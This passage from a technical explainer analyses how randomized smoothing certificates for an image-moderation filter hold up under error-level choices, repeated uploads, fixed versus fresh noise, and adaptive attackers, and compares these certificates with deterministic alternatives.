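The second row shows the filter's prohibited picture, whose radius shrinks from 1.16 to 1.14. A unanimous vote reduces the radius most because the radius depends entirely on how rare dissenting copies might be, and the sample contains none to count. To keep the original radius with a divided vote, the operator needs about five times as many copies, slightly more than with a unanimous vote.

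Lowering α makes some borderline pictures lose their certificate altogether. Certify needs about 50,500 of the 100,000 votes to put its lower bound above one half at α = 10⁻³, and about 51,100 at α = 10⁻¹². Few pictures have vote counts between these two thresholds, which fits the finding by Cohen and colleagues that certified accuracy on ImageNet is not very sensitive to α. Voráček calls the role of α "rather minor" for certificates in ℓ2 distance.

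When α is very small, failures elsewhere in the system start to matter. Voráček and Hein's repaired noise procedure may fail with probability up to four in a million per picture, which is negligible next to α = 0.001 but four million times larger than α = 10⁻¹². An operator who wants to claim a total failure probability of 0.001 over a billion certificates would have to make the noise procedure more precise too, because lowering α doesn't reduce that risk.

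### What a stricter level costs Predict

Predict decides from far fewer copies, so a stricter error level has a much larger effect. With 100 copies and a two-way vote, the winning label needs the following count:

| Error level α′ | Queries covered at τ = 0.001 | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 67 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 75 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 million | 81 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 billion | 85 |

If 80% of all possible noisy copies of a picture get the same label, Predict almost always returns a label at the usual level. At α′ = 10⁻¹², it would abstain on such a picture about 87% of the time, so the photo site would refuse many harmless pictures.

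On ImageNet at α′ = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues measured an abstention rate of 12% with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% over the same range, because the smoothed classifier mislabels many of the pictures it abstained on at 100 copies. An attacker can force far more abstentions than occurred on these ordinary test pictures.

Using more copies solves most of the problem. With 1,000 copies and α′ = 10⁻¹², a label needs about 613 votes, or 61%, which is less than the 67% Predict requires with 100 copies at the usual level. Abstentions on ordinary pictures should then stay below the published 12%, but each query would take ten times as much computation, or about 1.5 seconds on the 2019 hardware.

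The operator can give different errors different allowances. Suppose the site has certified 10,000 prohibited pictures, expects at most a million queries and accepts a total failure probability of τ = 0.001. Splitting τ equally between certificates and predictions gives α = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and α′ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The picture's radius falls from 1.16 to 1.15, and Predict with 100 copies needs 81 votes. Because a small α barely reduces the radius, it would make sense to give the predictions more than half of τ. The gain is modest, since Predict would still need 81 votes even if the predictions received all of τ.

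### Streams with no known end

Equal shares require a known maximum Q, because Q attempts use up all of τ. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) addresses the same problem in medical research, where new hypotheses keep arriving and their final number is unknown. The usual solution, called alpha-spending, is to give later tests smaller and smaller allowances that add up to τ even over infinitely many tests.

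A convenient choice for the filter gives query number t the allowance

τ/(t(t + 1)).

Each term equals τ/t − τ/(t + 1), so when the terms are added, all but the first and last parts cancel. The error probabilities allotted to the first T queries therefore sum to τ(1 − 1/(T + 1)), which is always less than τ. By the union bound, the chance of any error is at most τ, however long the site runs. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that alpha-spending is valid whatever the dependence between the tests, because the union bound makes no assumption about it.

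For certificates on arrival with τ = 0.001, the billionth query is allowed a failure probability of about 10⁻²¹. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies still certifies a radius of 3.30σ for that query, compared with 3.79σ for the first and 3.39σ for the millionth. If the operator had known in advance that there would be exactly a billion queries, equal shares would have allowed 3.45σ for each, so not knowing the number reduces the billionth query's radius by 0.15σ.

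Alpha-spending has a poor reputation in other fields. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* describes "alpha-death", in which the allowances become so small that almost no later test can succeed. Researchers who test drugs or genes often can't collect more data for each new hypothesis, and the effects they look for may be weak, but the filter's operator can draw more noisy copies. With 700,000 copies, the billionth query would get the same 3.81σ that a single certificate gets at α = 0.001.

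With a fixed 100 copies, Predict eventually suffers alpha-death, meaning that the allowed error level becomes too small for any vote to meet and the filter refuses every input. At the billionth query, Predict needs 95 of the 100 votes. After roughly 25 trillion queries, the schedule requires an error level below about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, which even a unanimous vote can't reach. The operator can prevent this by slowly increasing the number of copies as queries accumulate.

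For a fixed list of pictures, the operator can waste less of the allowance by using the Holm correction. For each picture, the operator tests the hypothesis that the picture can't be certified at a chosen radius, and issues a certificate if the test rejects that hypothesis. Holm tests the picture with the strongest evidence at τ/m, the next at τ/(m − 1), and so on until a test fails to reject. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), which certifies many predictions at once, starts from equal shares and recommends Holm as strictly better where it applies. But Holm has to sort all the results before it begins, so it doesn't suit uploads that arrive one at a time.

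Tian and Ramdas give a method for streams that passes the allowance of each successful test on to later tests, and they prove that it remains valid under any dependence between tests. In their simulations, it gained little unless the successes were clustered at the start. Their ADDIS-Spending method gained much more, but it requires the tests to be independent or dependent only over short stretches, which is hard to guarantee when an attacker chooses the next input. The photo site has little reason to take that risk, because a tenfold larger allowance would add only a few hundredths of σ to a unanimous certificate.

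### Several estimates inside one certificate

Some certificates depend on more than one estimate, and each estimate needs its own share of the allowed failure probability. The method of Sun and colleagues first uses one smoothed model to choose a noise level for the picture, then a second to label the picture at that level. An attacker could change the label by changing either result, so the method runs Certify twice and takes the smaller of the two radii.

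If the first certificate fails with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, the combined one holds with probability at least 1 − α − β. The proof is the union bound for two events, and it remains valid if both runs use related noise. In practice Sun and colleagues divide 0.001 equally between the two. They calculated what this does to the label's radius with 100,000 copies and σ = 1:

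| Share of copies that agree | Whole 0.001 for the label | Half for the label | One fifth for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.2900 | 2.2877 | 2.2848 |
| 80% | 0.8277 | 0.8267 | 0.8256 |
| 60% | 0.2409 | 0.2401 | 0.2391 |

The loss is below 1% everywhere. If the photo site applied this method to a billion uploads as they arrived, it would divide its allowed failure probability among the uploads, giving each 10⁻¹², and then between each upload's two certificates, giving each 5 × 10⁻¹³.

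A certificate can also need bounds for several labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) computes an interval for the vote share of every class and gives each of the c classes an error level of α/c. It uses a counterexample to show that α/2 would be too large. Jia and colleagues also divide α by the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an overall level of 0.001 would leave 10⁻⁶ for each.

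Voráček argues that splitting α into two parts is enough when a certificate needs only a lower bound for the leading label and an upper bound for its strongest rival. The operator doesn't know which rival is truly the strongest, but the label with the second-highest count received at least as many votes as that rival, so an upper bound computed from the higher count is safe for both. This is consistent with the warning, which concerns intervals that must hold for all classes at once. Certify uses 1 − p as the rival's share, so all of α can go to a single bound.

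### Sampling until a certificate appears

All of these sums assume that the operator counts every attempt, including each rerun of Certify after an abstention or a radius smaller than hoped for. If each run on a borderline picture has a 0.001 chance of producing a false certificate, the chance of at least one is 9.5% after 100 runs and 50% after 693. The chance approaches 1 as the runs continue, and a false certificate obtained this way can't be distinguished from one produced by a single run.

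Adding copies to the existing sample instead of starting over doesn't help. Suppose the true share of votes is exactly at the threshold for the radius the operator wants. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, as copies accumulate, the running count will eventually rise above its expected value by more than any fixed number of standard deviations. An operator who recomputes the standard bound after each copy and stops at the first success will therefore eventually stop at such a point.

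*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* has the operator either fix the stopping rule and the event to certify before drawing any samples, or use a bound that covers all possible choices at once. Voráček's confidence sequences, which let the operator stop at any time, are bounds of this second type.

Voráček builds them in two ways. One applies the union bound over the times at which the procedure computes an interval. It computes a new interval only when the number of copies has doubled, and the interval at 2^k copies gets an error level of α/(k(k + 1)), the same shrinking series that covers an endless stream of queries. By 131,072 copies it has computed only 17 intervals, and the latest has an error level of α/306. If all the copies agree, the certified radius at that point is 3.73σ. It would be 3.88σ if the operator had committed to exactly 131,072 copies at the outset,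 giving up the freedom to stop earlier or continue.

Computing an interval only when the number of copies doubles keeps the added width small. If the procedure computed an interval after every copy, the failure probability allowed for each one would shrink much faster, and the width of the intervals would contain a factor of log t where the doubling schedule has only log log t. Voráček proves that no confidence sequence can improve on the doubling schedule by more than a constant factor.

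The other construction assigns a hypothetical bettor to each possible value of the true share. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next copy will get the leading label, at odds that are fair if that value is correct. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance of the bettor ever holding 1/α units is at most α. With α = 0.001, the procedure discards a value once its bettor has 1,000 units. The remaining values form the interval. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies betting-based sequences to base classifiers that return continuous scores instead of single labels.

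Voráček measured the savings on CIFAR-10 for the task of deciding whether a picture can be certified at a given radius. The comparison was an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies, and allows each of the four attempts a quarter of α. The average number of copies per picture was:

| Model and radius | Earlier adaptive method | Betting sequence |
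|---|---|---|
| First model, 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| First model, 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| First model, 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |
| Retrained model, 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| Retrained model, 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| Retrained model, 2 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

The savings range from 17% to 73%, depending on the model and the radius. Both methods use a small fraction of the standard 100,000 copies because most pictures are clearly on one side of the threshold. This advantage over the standard number disappears if the operator wants to measure the radius accurately instead of checking it against a fixed value. The confidence sequences needed almost 200,000 copies on average to narrow the interval for the vote share to a width of 0.01, compared with about 769,000 for the earlier method.

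Checking uploads on arrival suits early stopping best, because the filter only has to decide whether each picture reaches a chosen radius r. Suppose r is 0.5, which at σ = 0.5 requires a vote share above 84.1%. If all copies agree, a plan fixed in advance needs 40 copies at α = 0.001 and 160 at α = 10⁻¹². The betting sequence needs 55 and 179, but it can continue if some copies disagree. Clear-cut uploads would then need little more computation than a call to Predict, even with α small enough for a billion uploads, and the filter would spend most of its computing time on pictures whose vote shares are close to the threshold.

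## Submitting the same input again

An attacker can retry with the same picture, because Predict draws fresh noise for each query and so takes a new vote even on a picture the filter has just blocked. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that this makes a randomized defence weaker than the same defence with its randomness removed. The argument is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how close the picture is to the edge of the certified radius.

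### The Nag Factor

Lucas and colleagues call the effect the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until a parent gives in. Their attacker submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model beyond the labels it returns.

Suppose a randomized classifier labels an input correctly with probability p on each query and draws its noise independently each time. The probability that all N answers are correct is then p^N. With p = 0.99, this is 37% after 100 queries and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000.

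If the operator instead draws the noise once and reuses it for every query, the classifier gives the same answer every time. Averaged over the possible draws, the probability that it is right on all N queries is then p, which is at least p^N. Fixed noise replaces a 1% risk on every query with a single 1% risk that the answer is wrong from the start. But a wrong answer then repeats on every query, so the attacker can use that picture as often as they like.

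Lucas and colleagues tested this on unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture through the base classifier, shuffled the resulting labels and divided them into groups of n. The most frequent label in each group counted as one prediction, so n = 100 gave 1,000 predictions per picture. They took the share of wrong predictions as the picture's error probability and used it to calculate how accuracy would fall over repeated attempts. For fixed noise, they made one prediction per picture and reused it, so accuracy stayed the same however many attempts the attacker made. With fresh noise, accuracy fell below that level for every n they tried, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used for Predict.

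The experiment overstates the danger to a filter with certificates, because it always took the most frequent label and never abstained. The pictures that lost accuracy also had close votes. With 100 copies and two labels, a simple majority errs more than about once in a thousand queries only if the correct label's true share is below 64%. At noise level 0.5, such a picture has a certified radius of at most 0.18. Pictures with larger certificates would have smaller error rates, which the experiment could hardly detect with 1,000 predictions per picture.

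### Retries inside the certified radius

A certificate sets a minimum for p, and the minimum depends on how far the attacker has moved the picture. Brau and colleagues describe smoothing in a way that makes this easy to see: if a label's vote share is converted with Φ⁻¹, the result changes by at most 1/σ times the distance moved. At a picture with certified radius R, the top label's share is at least Φ(R/σ). At distance d it is therefore at least

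Φ((R − d)/σ),

which is the earlier formula Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) written in terms of R. The protection against retries depends only on the gap R − d between the altered picture and the edge of the radius.

Take the filter's picture with R = 1.16 and an alteration of 0.5. "Prohibited" keeps at least 90.8% of the votes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the probability that a majority of n votes is wrong to exp(−2n(s − ½)²), where s is the correct label's true share. For 100 votes this is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so by the union bound a billion retries add less than 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the total failure probability. The exact probability is smaller still, as the first row of this table shows. All the figures are for 100 copies and the least favourable base classifier:

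| Distance of the altered picture | Share still "prohibited" | Simple majority says "allowed" | Predict returns "allowed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 91% | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0.75 | 80% | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.90 | 70% | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.00 | 63% | 0.3% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.10 | 55% | 13% | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.16 (edge) | 50% | 46% | 0.04% |

At the edge, the vote is equally likely to go either way, and the filter's only protection is the abstention rule, which limits the chance of error on each retry to α′. With α′ = 0.001, the actual error rate is 0.04%, so the attacker has an even chance of success after about 1,600 uploads of the same picture.

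The operator can avoid this by claiming less than the full radius. If the claim for this picture covers only alterations up to 0.90, Predict with 100 copies and its usual threshold of 67 votes keeps the total risk from a billion retries at about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Setting the level to α′ = 10⁻¹² instead protects the full radius but raises the threshold to 85 votes, so the filter refuses more harmless pictures. Claiming a smaller radius doesn't affect ordinary users, because the filter doesn't change.

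With more noisy copies, the operator needs a smaller gap, but no number of copies makes a simple majority safe at the edge itself. Suppose the operator uses a simple majority and wants the total risk from a billion retries to stay below 0.001. By Hoeffding's inequality, a gap of 0.57 is enough with 100 copies, 0.15 with 1,000 and 0.05 with 10,000. The operator could then claim radii of about 0.60, 1.01 and 1.12 for this picture.

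The same approach works when the site certifies each upload on arrival, and a gap of only 0.01 between the certified and claimed radii can be enough. Suppose the filter publishes only pictures certified as "allowed" with a radius of at least 0.5, while the operator claims protection only against alterations up to 0.49. If the smoothed classifier labels the original "prohibited", at most 83.6% of the altered picture's noisy copies can be "allowed". To issue the certificate, Certify would have to count about 84.5% of 100,000 copies as "allowed", which is more than seven standard deviations above that maximum. The chance of this is below 10⁻¹² per upload, even with α still set at 0.001, so the chance that any of a billion retries succeeds is below 0.1%.

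### When random answers hinder an attacker

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*. They found that a smoothed classifier resisted attacks better when it used fewer noisy copies of the input, which makes its answers more random.

Maho and colleagues attacked classifiers on 200 random pictures from the ImageNet validation set. The main classifier was an ordinary network smoothed at noise level 0.05 or 0.15, which lowered its accuracy by 3 and 12 percentage points respectively. They also tested a network retrained on noisy pictures, with noise level 0.25. The three attacks, RayS, SurFree and HSJA, use only the label the classifier returns. They usually do well within 1,000 queries, but the experiments allowed up to 2,000. Maho and colleagues measured robustness by the average size of the alteration each attack needed.

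All three attacks use binary search. The attacker starts with the original picture and a heavily altered version that gets a different label, then submits the picture halfway between them. The answer determines which half contains the boundary between the labels, and the attacker repeats the step on that half. Close to the boundary, a vote over few copies often gives a random answer, which can send the search into the wrong half. These errors affect HSJA badly because it works out the direction of the boundary by submitting many noisy versions of the point the search found. If that point is not on the boundary, the noisy versions may all get the same label, which sometimes made HSJA crash. RayS was less affected because it uses binary search only to refine its result.

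Both findings can hold because the attackers have different goals. Maho and colleagues consider an attacker who is still looking for a picture that works reliably. They call an altered picture adversarial at level P if the deployed classifier has at least probability P of giving it a different label from the one the smoothed classifier gives the original, and they consider levels of one half and above. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who already has a picture and needs it to succeed only once. On the photo site, a level of one in a thousand is enough for anyone willing to upload the picture a few thousand times.

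The two experiments also concern different distances. Maho and colleagues' attacks found alterations at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Random answers far outside the radius may slow down a real attacker, but a security claim based on certificates doesn't cover alterations that large. An operator who uses more copies to protect the certified region therefore loses some of this resistance without weakening the claim.

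An attacker with enough queries can also remove the randomness. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence against copying a model by training on its answers, points out that repeating a query and combining the responses recovers the clean signal. If the attacker submits each picture in a binary search m times and takes the most common answer, the result is roughly as reliable as one vote over m times as many noisy copies. Twenty steps locate the boundary to within a millionth of the starting distance. With 100 repetitions per step, the search takes 2,000 queries, which is the whole budget in Maho and colleagues' experiment. Randomness therefore increases the number of queries the search needs, and how much this helps the defender depends on the query budget.

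Attackers who know the model can often succeed without deliberately repeating an input. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retested five published defences that rely on randomness. Earlier attacks had averaged over many random draws at each step. Gao and colleagues used a single draw per step, often with more or smaller steps, and still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of inputs, because the randomness averaged out over the course of the attack. They also showed, in a simplified model of a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, that a majority vote restores the undefended classifier and removes the protection.

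In randomized smoothing, by contrast, a large vote converges on the smoothed classifier, which is itself robust. The vote removes the confusion at the boundary that Maho and colleagues measured. Designers still use that confusion deliberately. *PuriDefense* (2024), for example, cleans each patch of an image with a randomly chosen model to disrupt query-based attacks.

### Fixed noise

The remedy that follows most directly from Lucas and colleagues' argument is to draw 100 noise samples once and add the same ones to every upload, so that resubmitting a picture always gives the same result. However, an attacker who knows the samples can choose a picture that exploits them.

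Predict guarantees that 100 random noisy copies of a given picture will rarely misrepresent the full vote, provided the picture is chosen before the noise is drawn. Once the noise is fixed, the deployed filter is a deterministic function that returns the majority label of 100 specific copies. Even if the certificate guarantees that at least 63% of all possible noisy copies are "prohibited" at distance 1.0, an attacker who knows the noise can search that distance for a picture with 51 of its 100 specific copies labelled "allowed". There are too many candidate pictures for a union bound over them to be useful. The certificate remains true of the smoothed classifier, but the operator can no longer infer from it what the deployed filter will do. Lucas and colleagues therefore accept that the fixed-noise version has no valid certificate if the attacker knows the noise.

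In their tests, though, knowing the noise hardly helped the attacker. They attacked both versions with projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the picture step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. With about five or more copies, the fixed-noise and fresh-noise versions were equally robust. They conclude that the robustness they measured comes from combining several votes near the original picture and doesn't require unpredictable noise. They also recommend studying directly how much an attacker gains by knowing the noise.

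Fixing the noise had mixed effects on their other two defences. It made almost no difference to one, which used an energy-based model to move noisy inputs back towards natural-looking pictures. The other, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. The original version resisted attack on 88% of pictures, compared with 67% when it reused a single noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later evaluations found the robustness of diffusion-based cleaning had been overestimated, with one measuring it at 45.83%, so the 88% is probably too high. The 21-point drop still suggests that fixed noise can weaken a defence in practice.

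The smoothing result is encouraging for an operator who has no better option, but a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed, and certificates were meant to replace this kind of evidence. Keeping the noise secret would restore the guarantee for a first query, but an attacker who adapts to the filter's answers can gradually learn about the noise.

### Stored answers and altered copies

The operator can also draw fresh noise for each new picture and store the answer. If someone uploads the same file content again, the filter returns the stored answer, even if it was an abstention. Alternatively, the filter can avoid storage by computing the noise from the picture and a secret key. The same picture then always gets the same noise, and different pictures get unrelated noise. *ADS-C* does something similar in part of its defence, using a fixed seed to determine the random choice for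 each input. It accepts that some inputs will then get the wrong answer every time.

Either method makes exact retries useless, so the operator needs to count only distinct pictures in the query budget. But an attacker can make a distinct picture by changing one colour value by one step on the 0-to-255 scale. This moves the picture by a distance of 0.004, which no viewer would notice. The vote barely changes, but the filter treats the picture as new and draws new noise. A standard ImageNet-sized picture has 150,528 colour values, so there are about 300,000 such copies. Changing two values gives about 45 billion, all within a distance of 0.006.

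If altering a picture redraws the noise, a picture with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through keeps roughly that chance on each altered copy, and the attacker needs about as many uploads as before. Using the same noise for all pictures makes this attack harder, because a tiny change to the picture moves each of the 100 noisy copies by the same tiny amount, so few of them change their label. But an attacker might learn that noise, so the operator has to choose which of the two risks to accept.

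Storing the filter's answers also preserves its chance errors. If the filter once returns "allowed" for an altered prohibited picture, anyone who has the file can publish it again with certainty until the operator deletes the stored result. Storing answers is still worthwhile because it reduces computation and stops accidental retries, such as those from an app that resubmits a picture after a lost connection, but it doesn't justify a larger query budget in a claim about deliberate attackers.

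### Certificates that need no sampling

With a deterministic certificate, resubmitting an input gives the same result every time, and slightly altered versions inside the radius get the same label too. Hu and colleagues argue that sampled certificates are unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, because even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high and lowering it takes many more noisy copies. Whether that rate is too high depends on the application's requirements, but lowering it takes fewer extra copies than their argument suggests. Even a rate of α = 10⁻¹² takes only four or five times the usual 100,000 copies.

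Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt network gives deterministic certificates. Trained with extra pictures from a diffusion model, it labels 92.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, the version for small radii labels 57.0% correctly and certifies 41.2% at 0.14. The best sampled system described earlier certifies 64.4% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, so a photo site that switched to deterministic certificates would certify fewer pictures, and at a much smaller radius. It would also have to give up transformers, because Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. However, it could certify every upload with one pass through the network.

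Derandomized smoothing keeps the vote but replaces random noise with a finite set of variations that the system can evaluate in full. Unlike reusing 100 Gaussian samples, this makes the vote count exact, and the proof already assumes that the attacker knows the set. *AuditVotes* (2025) applies the method to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. A fixed hash function assigns each edge to one group, and the base classifier votes once on each group. Adding or deleting an edge therefore affects only one vote, so changing a few edges can't overturn a label with a large enough lead.

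For pictures, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) certifies sets of possible labels with a derandomized method, which needs no correction for sampling error. But it measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values (ℓ1 distance), while the filter uses ℓ2 distance. For an ImageNet-sized picture, a certified ℓ1 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.0026, so these certificates can't simply replace the filter's.

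Some faster methods are still random, although they look deterministic. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* passes the picture through the network once, derives an approximate probability distribution for the vote, and calculates a confidence bound from random samples of that distribution. This sampling takes much less computation than running the network on every noisy copy, and the method is up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the certificate still has an error probability for each run, and it also depends on how accurate the approximation is.

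Deterministic certificates can be false too, through errors in software or arithmetic. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that rounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with very small weights down to zero. A constant of zero means that no change to the input can affect the scores, so the certifier approved inputs that were not robust. The paper presents a replacement with a computer-checked proof of correctness.

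Even that proof assumes the network computes with exact numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from the verified certifier on networks using ordinary computer arithmetic. For three normally trained networks, Murray found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and found none for test pictures at the standard radii. Murray then assumed an attacker who controls the network's weights, and added large values that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the search refuted 0.25% of the certificates for handwritten digits, 2.5% for pictures of clothing and 7.9% for CIFAR-10.

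Murray's own certifier includes a bound on how far rounding can move the network's scores. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and takes milliseconds per input, though it handles only fairly simple network designs. An operator who relies on deterministic certificates needs a check like this, because an attacker can exploit a false certificate on every upload, and no α in the security claim accounts for that error.

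### Abstention and automatic resampling

Retries also make forced abstentions more harmful. If the photo site sent pictures on which Predict abstains to human moderators, an attacker could create about 7,800 cases to review with 10,000 uploads of a single picture at a distance of 1.0. A larger vote or the smaller radius that Cohen and colleagues suggest would limit this.

The problem is more serious if the software retries automatically. Suppose that whenever Predict abstains, the filter draws 100 new noisy copies and votes again, until it gets an answer. At the edge of the radius, each vote has a 0.04% chance of returning "allowed", the same chance of returning "prohibited", and a 99.9% chance of abstaining. The first answer is therefore equally likely to be either label, so the filter is wrong half the time, even though each vote's error probability is within the limit α′ = 0.001. The operator's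 log records all of these votes as a single query.

Claiming a smaller radius than the certified one helps here too. The filter that resamples until it gets an answer returns "allowed" about 0.07% of the time at a distance of 1.1, and less than once in 100 million times at 1.0. These probabilities are still higher than for a single vote at the same distance, because the filter discards abstentions and keeps only the votes with a clear winner.

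An operator who wants automatic resampling must limit the number of votes per query and count each one. With up to ten votes, the error allowed per query is 10α′, or 1% at the usual level. Keeping it at 0.1% requires α′ = 0.0001 for each vote, which raises the threshold from 67 out of 100 to 70. The filter could also add the new copies to the old ones instead of starting again, but it would need a bound that stays valid at every stopping point, such as Voráček's confidence sequences.

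The same problem can occur outside the filter, where it is easier to miss. A phone app might resubmit a refused picture several times before showing an error. If the server records only the final result, an attacker who uses that app gets several votes for each attempt the operator counts.

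## Inputs chosen in response to earlier answers

An adaptive attacker, such as one using binary search, studies each answer before choosing the next picture. The choice can depend on every earlier picture and answer and on complete knowledge of the base classifier. The total risk from such an attacker is still at most Qα′, provided the filter draws new noise for each picture after receiving it. If the filter reuses its noise, or if its error rate is only an average over typical pictures, this bound no longer holds.

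### Why fresh noise preserves the sum

Let H be the history before query number t, meaning all earlier pictures and answers and any random choices the attacker has made. The attacker's next picture depends only on H, so for any given H it is one definite picture. The filter then draws noise that has nothing to do with H. Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies just as it would to a picture chosen a year earlier:

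P(error at query t | H) ≤ α′, for every possible H.

Averaged over all histories, the error probability for query t is at most α′, so by the union bound the probability of at least one error in Q queries is at most Qα′. The same argument with Certify in place of Predict gives a bound of Qα for certificates on arrival.

Even the slightly smaller bound for independent errors, 1 − (1 − α′)^Q, remains valid if the attacker changes tactics or stops at any point. After any history without errors, the next answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α′. Multiplying these probabilities shows that every answer is correct with probability at least (1 − α′)^Q.

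The operator draws the noise for precomputed certificates before launch, so the risk from these certificates stays at mα whatever the attacker does later, even if the site publishes every radius. The total risk remains mα + Qα′ as long as Predict doesn't reuse the noise from Certify.

The proof puts no limit on what the attacker knows about the model. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the same threat model. The attacker knows the network's weights and the clean input, but has to choose the alteration without knowing the noise, which the system draws fresh for every query. Zargarbashi et al. point out that this doesn't require the seed to stay secret forever.

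The site must receive the picture before it draws the noise, and draw the noise before it answers. It could even use one noise sample for a whole batch of uploads, if every picture in the batch arrives before the draw and nobody sees an answer until the batch is closed. Noise computed from the picture and a secret key also works for distinct pictures, as long as the attacker can't predict it, which a weak random number generator would allow.

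Adapting helps the attacker in one way, because earlier answers can show which pictures have the closest votes. The sum already allows for this, since it uses the worst error rate at every query.

### Where the proof fails with fixed noise

If the filter draws its noise once and reuses it, every answer depends on that noise, so H contains information about it. Given H, the noise no longer has the distribution that Proposition 1 assumes, and the probability of an error at the next query can be as high as 1.

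In a toy example, a filter checks pictures with 100 pixels, and the attacker must make each pixel slightly brighter or slightly darker. The noise also brightens or darkens each pixel by the same amount, at random. The two changes cancel if they go in opposite directions; otherwise the pixel looks different in the noisy copy. The filter evaluates a single noisy copy and returns "allowed" if more than 80 pixels look different. For any pattern chosen before the noise is drawn, about 50 pixels match the noise on average, and the chance of more than 80 matches is about 1.4 in ten billion. The smoothed classifier therefore labels every pattern "prohibited".

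The picture also has a border of 81 pixels that the noise leaves alone. Each border pixel the attacker changes adds one to the count. The security claim covers only pictures with an untouched border, so the attacker can experiment with the border without breaching the claim. If the noise is fixed, the attack goes as follows:

1. Submit any pattern and use binary search to find the smallest number of border changes that gets the answer "allowed". This takes at most seven queries, and the count is then exactly 81.
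2. Reverse one of the 100 pixels. If the answer becomes "prohibited", that pixel had matched the noise; if not, it hadn't. Restore the pixel and repeat for the others, which takes 100 queries in all.
3. Submit the pattern that matches the noise in all 100 places, with the border untouched. The count is 100, and the filter returns "allowed".

The attacker always succeeds within 108 queries. With fresh noise, the same final picture would get through 1.4 times in ten billion. The photo site's filter would be harder to attack because it votes over 100 copies with 150,528 values each, and knowing the noise hardly helped in the experiment by Lucas and colleagues. But the bound on the error probability no longer holds in either case.

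### Reusing one sample for many questions

Statisticians study the same problem under the name adaptive data analysis. A researcher queries a dataset and uses the answer to choose the next query. Each answer would be reliable if the researcher had fixed the query beforehand. After many rounds, though, the queries may be fitted to chance features of that dataset, and the researcher may report a pattern that doesn't exist elsewhere.

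A counting argument gives a limit on how much reuse is safe. Predict can return "allowed" or "prohibited", or abstain. Before the filter draws its noise, one could in principle write down the attacker's complete plan, with a first picture, three possible second pictures, nine possible third pictures, and so on. For Q queries, the plan contains at most (3^Q − 1)/2 pictures. This list is fixed before the draw, so the union bound applies, and a total of τ = 0.001 requires an error level of about 0.002/3^Q for each picture.

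With 100 fixed copies, the strictest level that even a unanimous vote can meet is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. That is enough for 6 × 10²⁶ pictures chosen in advance, but for only 56 queries from an adaptive attacker. Each further adaptive query would need about 1.6 more copies, so the number of copies must grow in proportion to the number of queries. For pictures chosen in advance, it only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of pictures.

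Adding a little random error to each answer reduces how much it reveals about the sample. With that precaution, the number of adaptive questions a dataset can support grows roughly with the square of its size. Scientists need such methods because new data is expensive, but the filter's operator can generate new noise with almost no computation and so has little reason to reuse old noise.

The problem can also arise without an attacker. Zargarbashi and colleagues encountered it while tuning the threshold of a robustness test that takes less computation. If they searched for the best threshold and computed its error bound from the same noise samples, they could pick a threshold that looked safe only on those samples. So they choose a candidate with one set of noise and check it with a second, independent set. Because the candidate doesn't depend on the second set, the ordinary bound applies.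 If the check fails, the test approves nothing, and a second check would need its own share of the failure allowance.

### Selecting from published radii

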